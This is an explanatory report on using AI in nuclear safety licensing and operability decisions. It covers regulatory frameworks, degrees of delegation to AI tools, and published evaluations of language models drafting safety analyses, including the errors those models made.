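# Can AI systems be trusted to advise on nuclear safety decisions? The arguments for and against

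## How nuclear safety decisions are made

Nuclear safety means keeping radioactive material contained and people's radiation doses low, in normal operation and when something goes wrong. In a power reactor, much of this depends on cooling. Uranium fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling it can melt and release radioactive material. Operators therefore have to show in advance, on paper, that the cooling will work when they need it. They and their regulators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for this paperwork, and engineers disagree about how far AI output can replace their own judgement that a plant is safe enough.

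### Who decides

The licensee, the organisation that holds the licence to run the site, makes the first decision. It has the prime responsibility for safety there and cannot delegate that responsibility, according to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator. ONR's inspectors use the principles as their standard for assessing safety. The draft is meant to replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

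Before anyone acts on a safety argument, the licensee has it reviewed by engineers who did not write it. In the UK, the site licence also requires a nuclear safety committee, which advises on the more significant proposals. The regulator's inspectors then sample the licensee's work rather than repeat it, looking more closely where the hazard is high or the design is new. They judge whether the licensee has shown what the law requires. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same role and stations inspectors at each operating plant.

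### What a safety case contains

A British licensee sets out its reasons in a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. For example, a licensee might claim that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument might be that the fuel's metal casing always stays well below the temperature at which it fails, and the evidence would be calculations, test results and operating records. The safety case for a whole power station is a hierarchy of documents, with an overall report at the top and analysis reports, test data and training records at the bottom. It leads to practical requirements, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules and emergency plans. In the US, the safety analysis report serves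 most of the same purposes, and the "technical specifications" in the licence contain the operating limits.

The analysis starts with a list of what could go wrong, including equipment failures, human errors, fires, floods and earthquakes. Engineers then work out the fault sequences, which are the chains of events that could follow from each fault. For example, a pipe breaks, water escapes, the reactor shuts down, and the emergency pumps either start or fail to start. The engineers study these sequences in two ways.

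In deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a fault happens, that the worst single failure occurs in the safety equipment, that as much other equipment is out for maintenance as the rules allow, and that the plant started in the least favourable state permitted. The remaining equipment must still keep the fuel cool. In its draft, ONR expects this analysis for faults more frequent than about once in 100,000 years, which make up the plant's "design basis". For faults more frequent than once in 1,000 years, the calculated dose to someone off the site should stay within 1 millisievert, the UK's yearly limit for a member of the public. The licensee must also show that there is no "cliff edge", where a small change in an assumption would make the consequences far worse.

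Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often each accident sequence will occur. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, and each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, and the whole sequence occurs once in 100 million years. But if a shared cause, such as the same maintenance error, also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the sequence is about eleven times as frequent, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

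In a report for the AI Now Institute that is highly critical of AI in nuclear licensing, Guerra and Khlaaf trace the method to a 1975 American study. The study estimated the chances of core damage, of a release from the containment, and of illness and death. They also note that its reliability data were uncertain and that it overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. Estimates of this kind cover only the accident sequences that analysts think to include.

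Any single analysis may be wrong and any single device may fail, so designers rely on defence in depth, a series of barriers that are as independent of one another as possible. ONR's draft has five levels: conservative design that prevents failures; controls and alarms that catch abnormal operation; safety systems, such as emergency cooling pumps, that deal with design-basis faults; measures for severe accidents; and emergency response on and off the site.

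### How safe is safe enough

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually render as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, this has meant taking a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR expects an adequate safety case to demonstrate that the licensee has met this duty. Under the draft principles for its inspectors, a yearly risk of death from accidents above 1 in 10,000 for any individual is unacceptable, and inspectors should not press for improvements when the risk is below 1 in a million. Between these levels, much is open to argument. In November 2025 the UK government published *Ways of Working*, a set of principles to guide the industry in applying the test.

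The American test is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that Congress left undefined. The NRC applies it through detailed regulations and presumes that a plant that complies with them is safe enough. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. To require improvements beyond that level, the NRC must generally show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. So a British licensee has to keep looking for further reasonable precautions, while an American one that meets the rules has in principle done enough. No one can calculate from a plant's data alone whether a precaution is reasonable or protection is adequate.

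### A degraded pump

An example with invented figures shows where judgement comes in. A reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, A and B, either of which can do the job alone. In an accident, a pump must deliver at least 100 litres of water a second. Pump A delivered 110 in one routine test and 104 a year later. The flow meter may be wrong by 2 litres a second either way, and the next test is three months off. The decision is whether the plant may keep running. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of the manual for American inspectors, gives the procedure for making it.

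The facts are the two readings, the meter's tolerance, the pump's maintenance history and the manufacturer's documentation. Collecting them is harder than it sounds. The NRC gives an example in which an operator judges an emergency diesel generator with a warm bearing fit for service, and an inspector then points to a temperature trend that nobody had identified or a restriction in the manufacturer's manual.

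The next step is to calculate what Pump A will deliver at its next test, in three months. Its measured flow has fallen by 6 litres a second in twelve months, or half a litre a second each month, so it should deliver 102.5 litres a second. But if the meter's error is at its worst, the pump delivered 112 a year ago and delivers 102 today. At that rate it will deliver 99.5 at the next test, which is below the limit. Both calculations assume that the decline continues in a straight line, which is fair for slow wear but wrong for a crack that is about to give way.

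Someone then has to judge whether this margin and this uncertainty are acceptable. Even on the pessimistic reading, the pump is good enough today. The NRC asks for "reasonable assurance" that it can do its job, which should mean a high degree of confidence but not certainty. A pump can pass even if its chance of failure has risen. The NRC attaches no number to "high", and the evidence may include analysis, a partial test, operating experience and engineering judgement. The plant may not argue that the pump hardly matters because an accident is unlikely in the next three months. An operable pump must be able to work when an accident happens, so the NRC does not accept probabilistic risk assessment as a basis for this decision, though the plant may use it to decide how urgent the matter is. As a middle course, the plant can keep the pump in service and test it every two weeks, to catch any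 further decline before the flow reaches the limit.

The licensed senior reactor operator on shift has sole authority to decide whether pump A is operable or inoperable, the only two options. Engineers may prepare the evaluation, but the operator approves it. If the operator declares the pump inoperable, the plant may run on pump B alone for a fixed time, such as 72 hours. If pump A is still inoperable by then, the operators must shut down the reactor or take another action the licence permits, as NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains. An NRC inspector who disagrees with the operator must present credible technical evidence that is new or different, and can escalate the dispute through NRC's management.

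If the test had shown 99, the rules would have left no room for judgement. The crew would have had to declare the pump inoperable at once, and could have recalibrated the meter and repeated the test only afterwards. In Britain, the limits come from the plant's own safety case, but they also leave some decisions to judgement. Under ONR's draft, when a licensee wants to run for a while at heightened risk, inspectors should not accept a justification that rests only on the short duration or only on numerical estimates.

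People sometimes get these decisions wrong. At Indian Point in New York State, workers found a cooling-water pipe leaking in April 2016, and the NRC later ruled that the owner had not properly reviewed whether the system was still operable, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* reports that NRC inspectors found a maintenance failure at that South Carolina plant. Since 2017, the licensee had failed to plan or carry out preventive maintenance on a valve linkage of an emergency feedwater pump. The NRC rated the matter of low safety significance. The owner's chief nuclear officer, Eric Carr, had responded to the preliminary finding with the company's own evaluation of a test from November 2025, and NRC inspectors then challenged parts of the company's analysis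 of the causes.

### The two kinds of AI

A narrow machine learning model learns to do one task from labelled examples. To build a model that finds cracks in welds, developers collect thousands of images that human inspectors have marked as cracked or sound. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the inspectors' marks, and the developers then test it on images that were not used in training. The model outputs a label, usually with a score. A similar model for pump A might sort vibration recordings into "normal wear" and "possible crack". Both applications that ONR studied with industry in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) were of this type and worked on visual data.

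A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes an answer by making such predictions repeatedly. It doesn't need to be retrained for each task, so an engineer could use the same model to summarise pump A's history, draft the evaluation for the operator, or advise on whether the pump should stay in service.

A model's training data will seldom include one plant's maintenance records, so developers add retrieval. Software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then draw on the passages in its answer, often with references that the engineer can look up. But the search may miss the one report that matters or return a superseded edition of a manual, and the model may misread a relevant passage.

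An AI system may also hallucinate, which means presenting as fact a statement that is false or has no source. For example, it might write that the manufacturer of pump A allows operation down to 95 litres a second when the manual contains no such figure. The sentence would look like the true ones around it. Retrieval makes hallucinations rarer and easier to catch but doesn't rule them out.

Regulators have not ruled out either kind. ONR's draft principles allow AI to help write a safety case, provided that the case's owner oversees what it generates and tells the reader where it has had a substantial influence. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), distinguishes systems whose output people can check before acting on it. Advice on pump A would fall into this group,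 since there is time to check it. The three regulators warn that an unnoticed error could still do serious harm, and they call for robust verification. Guerra and Khlaaf make a more basic objection, arguing that licensing exists so that people reason about a plant and come to understand why it is safe, and that a generated document does not give them that understanding.

In the pump example, software can clearly help find the old readings and do the calculations. The dispute is over how much the operator may rely on a machine's assessment that pump A's margin is acceptable, and what evidence would justify that reliance.

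## Advice and decision: how much is handed over

Companies that sell AI to nuclear plants usually describe it as an assistant and leave the formal decision to its users. That description is little guide to how much of the thinking the assistant has taken over. Delegation means letting a machine's output replace part of a person's judgement, whether or not a person signs off on the decision. The table shows seven degrees of delegation, using the worn pump A from the earlier example.

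| Degree | What the machine does about pump A | What a wrong output could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Retrieves old test results and the manufacturer's manual | The one report that matters stays in the archive |
| Sorting | Files the report of the falling flow as urgent or routine | Nobody evaluates the pump for weeks |
| Drafting | Writes the evaluation for the operator to approve | A false figure enters the plant's records |
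| Analysing | Forecasts the flow at the next test | Nobody expects the flow to drop below the limit |
| Recommending | Advises keeping the pump in service | The operator accepts a bad argument |
| Deciding | Declares the pump operable unless someone objects | The plant runs with a pump that cannot do its job |
| Acting | Starts, stops or isolates the pump | The pump is unavailable in an accident |

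A higher degree of automation isn't always more dangerous. A search tool that misses a report of a cracked pump shaft could do more harm than a program that switches off the office lights.

How much of a decision is handed over also depends on the procedure around the software. A program that labels weld images is an aid if a radiographer looks at every image, but it makes most of the decisions if the radiographer looks at only one in ten. One way to tell is to suppose that an output is wrong and everybody follows the procedure. If nobody would notice the error before the plant acted on it, the program has in effect made the decision.

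### Tools at work in American plants

The most widely available tool mainly finds information. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was ready for use across the North American nuclear fleet. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped to develop it, and their member plants can use it.

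NIVA has two parts. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches records of past problems by meaning as well as by keyword, so a question about pump A's falling flow could bring up a report that mentions only "reduced discharge". Both use a family of search models trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA also draws on non-public material, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

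The answers include citations, but these don't show which reports the search missed. An engineer who asks whether other plants have had the same trouble, and gets three reports, may conclude that there are only three. The engineer has then left a question of fact to the software without anyone noticing.

NIVA's developers also want it to do more than search. Austin (2026) listed "decision support" among its aims in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a set of slides for an NRC symposium in March 2026, and warned that all the screenshots showed unverified output. The troubleshooting assistant that Atomic Canyon plans to pilot later in 2026 would come close to making recommendations, because it would guide users through technical questions.

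Sorting matters because there are so many reports. Staff at American plants file a condition report on anything amiss, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault. A single plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 a year, according to Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*. An engineer must review each one to see whether it describes a failure of high safety significance, so even the sorting involves a safety judgement.

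Nuclearn sells software called CAP AI that categorises these reports and routes them to the right people. About half of the American nuclear fleet uses it, according to *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by the investor SJF Ventures. In one case, the investor writes, CAP AI and a second Nuclearn tool automated 87% of more than 38,000 reports with 99.95% accuracy, saving engineers over 5,600 hours. The second tool does evaluations under the Maintenance Rule, the NRC regulation that makes plants monitor whether maintenance is keeping important equipment working, so the figures cover more than clerical routing.

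SJF Ventures has money in Nuclearn and gives no method for either percentage. If "accuracy" means the share of automated reports that the software handled correctly, it got about 17 of roughly 33,000 reports wrong. Whether that is good depends on whether those 17 described serious failures, which are rare. If only 15 of the 33,000 reports had described one, a program that marked every report as unimportant would have scored slightly better than 99.95%. Nuclearn's own marketing paper, *Backlogs are risk*, assumes a lower rate of automation. It estimates that automating about 50% of screening would save five hours a day, based on 40 reports a day at 15 minutes each.

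If no engineer reads the reports that the software handles, the software decides which problems can wait. When it misfiles a report, nobody works on the fault until it is noticed some other way. A persistent fault tends to produce more reports, and someone may notice it on a routine inspection.

Other tools draft documents or help with analysis. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that it gets "maybe" 70 to 90% of the way and that the expert remains responsible. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reports that Blue Wave AI Labs worked with two operators, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, on software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. These limits restrict how hard operators may run the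 fuel. A forecast may affect how close to the limits they plan to run, but it doesn't change the limits themselves.

In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with operator logs, work orders and procedures to help engineers diagnose faults and manage alarms in real time. The company says that several plants already use it. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* article of October 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That is hard to reconcile with what Equipment AI does. It may well not operate any valves, but an engineer who uses it to tell a nuisance alarm from a real one is relying on it for a judgement about a running plant.

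### Three British designs

The American announcements give little detail about who checks what. The proposals in ONR's sandbox report of April 2026 are more specific. In a regulatory sandbox, a company and regulators work through a proposed use before the company seeks approval. This one covered weld inspection and two uses in nuclear waste. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, but said that each system's ability to meet the safety requirements would depend on its detailed design.

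Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want AI to do the first inspection of weld radiographs, images that show flaws inside the metal. A human radiographer now looks for pores, wormholes (elongated gas cavities) and places where the metal has not fused. In the proposed system, one AI component would separate films with defects from films without, and a second would sort the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable". A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but check the rest only periodically.

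A radiographer is more likely to catch the AI's false alarms than its missed defects. When the AI reports a defect, a radiographer looks at the film and can correct a mistake, but when it misses one, the film is cleared and probably nobody looks at it.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 welds have actionable defects and the AI finds 18 of them, matching the developers' 90% detection target. If the radiographer then checks a random tenth of the cleared films, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the two missed defects is about 19%. The other 81% of the time, both defective welds go through and the clean sample gives the radiographer no reason to doubt the system. Sampling can reveal that a tool has become much worse, but it is unlikely to catch any particular defect the tool misses.

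A missed defect does not by itself cause an accident. ONR describes the system as one part of defence in depth, and a later test or inspection may find the defect. A human radiographer would miss some defects too. Still, when the AI clears a film that falls outside the sample, it has made the inspection decision, even though the proposal keeps a qualified radiographer in the process. This is more worrying because the developers train and test the models only on images of defects, while most films the system would see in use should show sound welds.

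In the work on radioactive sludge, the software only gives advice. A camera films drops of sludge, and the software traces each drop's outline, measures how it deforms and infers how runny the sludge is. The operator gets the result as a number, and qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage skip. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites, took part in the work.

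If the number is wrong, the staff may overfill or underfill the skip. An experienced operator who can see the sludge or has a laboratory measurement may notice that the number is implausible and reject it. But if the staff have only the number, and a procedure converts it into a fill level, they can only carry out the AI's decision. ONR describes the staff as having the final say but doesn't specify a second measurement.

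The preliminary accuracy target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly, in sets of three. If the system does that in every set, staff can use the middle value and be right each time. If it is right about only two thirds of drops on average, and the errors are independent, at least two values will be wrong in about 26% of sets. The errors may not be independent, though, because a dirty lens could spoil all three values at once. The developers have not yet built the training data and will probably do so by dropping materials of known runniness on a test rig, so the system's accuracy on real sludge is not yet known.

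**Sorting waste.** To separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive waste, the AI picks out specific items by sight, which operators now do by hand. A gamma detector that uses no AI then verifies how radioactive those items are. This looks like the best protected of the three designs, because a camera and a radiation detector work on different physical principles, and whatever causes an error in one is unlikely to cause an error in the other.

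The detector may miss the same waste that the AI misses because, according to ONR, it verifies the items that the AI has identified. If a batch contains 100 items of intermediate-level waste and the AI picks out 80, in line with its current detection rate of about 80%, the detector can confirm those 80 and reject anything the AI picked out by mistake. It can't catch the other 20 unless it also scans what the AI left behind. The existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma checks, has a record of no items sent to the wrong category, and the developers want to keep that record. With detection at 80%, they can do so only if something else catches the missed items. Scanning all the waste would be the obvious solution, if it is practical at the speed they want.

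ONR suggests starting with stricter controls, measuring both false alarms and misses during early operation, and relaxing the controls only where experience shows they are unnecessary. For this application, the operator would have to search the rejected waste as well as the selected items, because the misses would be in the rejected waste.

### How the three regulators grade AI

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC sort AI systems by how much they do without people and by how badly their failure could affect safety or security. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and the regulators don't claim that the scheme quantifies the risk.

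| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with a person supervising or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Most freedom to deploy | Needs upkeep so that performance does not decline; people have less time to step in |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must verify outputs robustly before acting on them | The AI must work properly, or more robust systems must contain its failures |

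The regulators put tools that help design or maintain safety systems in the lower left box, and AI-optimised control and protection in the lower right. The two boxes differ in whether people have time to check an output before anyone acts on it.

The weld system is difficult to place. There is plenty of time to look at a radiograph before a weld goes into service, which puts the system on the left, but the AI clears most films and a person supervises by sampling, which fits the heading on the right. Having time to check doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A licensee that placed the system on the left because a radiographer could look at every film would be taking credit for a check that its own procedure leaves out.

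The consequences of failure can be just as hard to judge. In an example from the paper, AI analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and determines whether some of the work can be dropped. Although the turbine is not a reactor safety system, less maintenance could make it trip, or shut down automatically, more often. Each trip could also shut down the reactor and put needless demands on its protection systems, reducing the safety margin.

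The paper also warns of common-cause failure when several reactors rely on the same AI system. This risk applies to a tool like NIVA, which is low on the scale of delegation but available across the fleet. An engineer with a bad search habit affects one plant, but if a shared search model consistently ranks one kind of pump failure too low, engineers at every plant that uses it may miss the same warning.

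### Machines that act

Every nuclear plant already has a reactor protection system that shuts the reactor down, without waiting for an operator, when the pressure or temperature passes a set limit. The regulators call this automation because the system follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. They reserve the word autonomy for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. Engineers can trace the logic of a protection circuit to work out what it will do, but they can't do this for many AI systems, which makes it harder to show that those systems will behave properly in a rare accident.

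In September 2026, Patel reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a real reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Ordinary control software can do that too, so the result is not in itself evidence that an AI can run a reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's PROMETHEUS project with the chipmaker NVIDIA has a more ambitious aim, to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

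Much of the research on AI control of reactors uses simulations. In one common method, reinforcement learning, a program moves the simulated control rods and gets a score for keeping the power near a target. Over many attempts, it learns which movements score well. The simulation can be restarted after a mistake, so the program can explore situations that nobody would allow in a real plant. But the simulator contains only the physics and faults that its builders put in. If they left out a stuck valve, the program will never encounter one in training. A high score shows that the program can control the simulation, but researchers still need evidence that the simulation matches the plant where it matters.

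Restricting what the AI may do is one way to limit the damage. The three regulators suggest that conventional systems could set bounds on its inputs and outputs. In an invented example, the AI may adjust a reactor's power between 60 and 100%, while a separate protection system shuts the reactor down if it exceeds a safe limit. Engineers then have to show that every setting in that range is safe, including rapid swings between settings, and that the AI can't interfere with the protection system. This is a much smaller task than showing that the AI always chooses well, but the restriction also leaves the AI with much less to decide.

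### What the rules reserve for people

In the United States, the NRC licenses each person who operates a reactor. Under the regulations in force in 2025, only licensed operators, licensed senior operators and supervised trainees could use the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Anyone operating other equipment that might affect the power needed a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. In an emergency, the crew could depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator had to approve this first. The decision on pump A in the earlier example also belongs to a licensed senior operator. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, so these rules may have changed.

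Britain has no equivalent national licence for reactor operators. The standard site licence conditions require the licensee to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced people carry out duties that may affect safety. Where appropriate, the licensee must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise such operations. The licensee assesses and appoints these people itself, and ONR oversees its arrangements.

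Both systems would make it hard to hand the controls to an AI. The three regulators acknowledge that adding a machine decision-maker could have profound effects on the licensing of reactor operators. The rules do much less to limit delegation before the final decision. A senior operator who spends a minute approving an AI's draft satisfies the rule about who decides, just as one who spends an hour working through the evidence on pump A does, but may not have the reasonable assurance that the NRC expects. And if a plant let software screen condition reports before they reached the control room, and the software filed a report of pump A's falling flow as routine, the senior operator might never see it.

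## Competence: what AI has been shown to do in safety analysis

Evaluating pump A takes at least four abilities: recalling how such pumps fail and what the rules require, drafting the document without changing the test results or the manual's limits, calculating the flow to expect in three months, and noticing what is missing, such as a repair record that nobody sent. A language model may do one of these well and another badly, so a general claim that AI can "do safety analysis" means little unless we know which ability was tested.

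### A chapter for a gas reactor

The most detailed test of drafting comes from Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main laboratory for reactor research. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had software write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter describes the plant and gives an overview of the safety case. The reactor would sit in DOME, the laboratory's facility for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

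The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They gave it an outline, instructions for each section and a set of engineering documents, including a hazard evaluation and an analysis of how the equipment could fail. People had therefore already done the safety analysis, and the team was testing whether the tool could restate it accurately. The results don't show that the tool could have found the hazards itself.

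For one section, on the plant's main structures, the team also tried two newer models, GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude. The design allows the containment building to leak up to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a set test pressure. Both newer models gave this limit correctly, but the Microsoft tool's draft gave 10,500, which no source document supported. If a later test measured a leak of 8,000, the building would pass under the draft's limit even though it exceeded the real one.

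The team scored the three versions of the section from 1 (poor) to 5 (no significant deficiencies).

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

ChatGPT got full marks for facts although its section left out the reactor protection system, one of the plant's most important safety systems. The omission counted against it under technical semantics instead, so a reader who saw only the factual score would not know the system was missing.

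Claude's version got full marks throughout, but a passage that the evaluators quote with approval seems inconsistent. It describes a protection system with "2-out-of-4" voting, in which two of four channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, but lists only three channels, A, B and C. There may be a fourth elsewhere in the design, or the design documents may contradict one another, which would be unsurprising for a hypothetical reactor. If they do, a model could follow them faithfully and still pass on their error. A careful safety analyst would ask about the fourth channel in either case, but Sinha Roy and colleagues don't comment on it.

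The systems compared also differed in both the model and the software around it. The Microsoft tool searched the source documents with a component from December 2022 that could not read tables or images, while the chatbots did not depend on it. The search, as well as GPT-4o, may therefore have contributed to the wrong leak rate. The scores cover a single section, the output varies between runs, and the team acknowledges that there is no objective standard for grading this kind of document.

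Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter, but only in the GPT-4o version. They found references to boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are common in water-cooled reactors, but this design does not rely on them for safety. One analyst objected to a stated power of 600 megawatts, thirty times DOME's maximum. The chapter contained few other numbers, and it included fragments of exchanges between the tool's components.

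The reviewers suspected that some of these errors came from the tool's general knowledge of gas-cooled reactors. Where it lacked a fact about this reactor, it apparently filled in what is typical of reactors. These errors are hard to spot because the same sentence would be correct in many other safety documents.

The tool's settings also affected the content, even with the same reactor, documents and model. The software cuts the source documents into chunks, scores each chunk for relevance to the section, and passes on only those above a threshold. With the threshold at 20%, the text included secondary control centres and decontamination facilities that sounded right but had no clear basis in the documents. At 100%, it left out the wind and snow loads. An engineer approving such a chapter would want to know the threshold, but it can't be determined from the finished text.

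The reviewers estimated that starting from this draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Nobody timed either method, although the study's later pages call the saving "demonstrated". Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, originally proposed a more demanding evaluation, in which independent analysts would compare the AI's version with DOME's approved safety analysis and government staff would then carry out a mock regulatory review. The case study reports neither step. The approved analysis followed an older template, so the team could not compare it with the new chapter section by section.

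### A licence chapter in a day

A month later, the Department of Energy announced a larger drafting job in *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, turned the preliminary safety analysis of the same generic gas reactor into 208 pages in the format of an NRC application. It took one day, and the department says the work usually takes a team four to six weeks. The result was one chapter of a licence application, chapter 5, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), though FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* described it as a licence application.

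The four to six weeks is a typical figure, not a measurement, because no team did the same job alongside the software. The single day is the time the software took to generate the text. Experts had already written the source documents and the software's instructions on what each section needed and how to cite sources. Another expert checked the output afterwards.

That expert called the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning the first complete version of an engineering document, which engineers expect to correct. The department published no scores or error counts, and its partners were still developing a rubric for grading the tool, so one reader's favourable opinion of 208 pages is harder to interpret than Idaho's list of errors in a single chapter.

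The department did disclose that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, a reactor's coolant might normally leave the core at 700 to 750°C and have a safety limit of 850°C. If the draft gave 850°C as the top of the operating range, the plant could run right up to the limit with no margin for a fault. A reader who looked up the number would find it correctly copied from the source, and the citation wouldn't reveal that the draft misstates what the number is for.

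Gordian also listed information that was missing from its sources or inconsistent between them. The department calls this list comprehensive, but it reports no count of any gaps Gordian missed. Verifying the claim would require such a count, based on an independent search of the same documents.

### Checks that nobody made

A plant that wants to run at higher power has to ask the NRC to amend its licence and explain how the change affects each important piece of equipment. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) had language models draft parts of such a request for the Farley plant in Alabama, then compared the drafts with the request that the plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, submitted in 2019. The team, also at Idaho National Laboratory, mostly used AiVA, the laboratory's own assistant based on GPT-4o.

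AiVA wrote one paragraph about the drives that move the control rods in and out of the reactor, with the equivalent paragraphs from other plants as examples. A specialist found the wording mostly acceptable and thought it covered the main points. But the paragraph stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within the allowed limits, when nobody had calculated those loads. It also gave the temperature of the coolant entering the reactor as 554.2°F instead of the correct figure for Farley, 541.1°F.

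The team then let AiVA draw on pages from Farley's documents to see whether that would fix the errors. The new draft still had the wrong temperature (553.8°F), cited the 1974 edition of an engineering code instead of the 1968 edition, and again included a false claim that a review had taken place. A much smaller model, which the laboratory had trained further on NRC documents, more or less copied the paragraph from a request by the Catawba plant.

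The false claims about completed checks look like the most serious of these errors. An engineer can compare a temperature with the plant's records, but a statement that the loads remain within limits implies that someone calculated them. The statement was true in the earlier requests because engineers had done the calculation, but the model reproduced it without doing one. Similarly, evaluations of worn pumps often include a statement that the maintenance team ruled out a cracked shaft. A model might repeat this in an evaluation of pump A, and the operator would then approve the pump based on an inspection that never happened.

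Mapes and colleagues then generated the technical content of the whole request, about 150 pages, and measured how closely it resembled the text of the real request. Further training on NRC documents improved the resemblance, while retrieval made no significant difference. Resemblance is a weak test of a safety document, though, because a draft with 554.2 in place of 541.1, or with a "not" left out, is nearly identical to the correct text.

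### Gaps and contradictions

Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, also Idaho researchers, designed a drafting system to show where information is missing rather than gloss over the gaps. *From Data to Evidence* describes their test of it on the safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a research reactor at Idaho State University. They gave the system about 140 documents and asked it to draft the 53 sections specified in NRC guidance.

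The system first runs a program that searches the documents for each topic the guidance requires and warns the analyst if it finds too little. A language model then drafts the section from the retrieved passages. It is instructed to cite a passage for every claim and to insert a visible marker wherever information is missing. Another program flags any sentence that resembles none of the retrieved passages. Once all the sections are ready, a final scan looks for quantities that have different values in different places.

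The first draft took about 90 minutes. The model wrote 47 sections, and the other six were about systems that this reactor doesn't have. The draft contained 201 gap markers, spread over 28 sections. The scan, a simple program that compares values as text, found three contradictions, including a thermal power that differed between two chapters because one source gave a design limit from before a licence amendment. Finding these is a real achievement, because such contradictions are easy to overlook when different people write the chapters months apart. But comparing values as text also causes false alarms, because the program treats the same pressure in two different units as a conflict.

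Mandelli and colleagues argue that a human author might have written around the gaps without anyone noticing them. That is plausible, but they didn't have people draft the same sections, so the pilot can't show whether the system finds more gaps than a good licensing engineer would.

The draft also contained unmarked errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the AGN-201M uses low-enriched uranium, and another omitted the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide embedded in polyethylene. In six cases the draft made claims about systems the reactor lacks, because nobody had yet told the software they were absent. Three sections repeated themselves, one for more than 180,000 characters. The researchers report four critical factual errors in their summary but describe only the two about the fuel.

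They then adjusted the instructions for nine sections, ran them again, and counted no remaining unsupported claims. Because they already knew which errors to correct, a test on a second reactor, where nobody had found the errors in advance, would be more useful.

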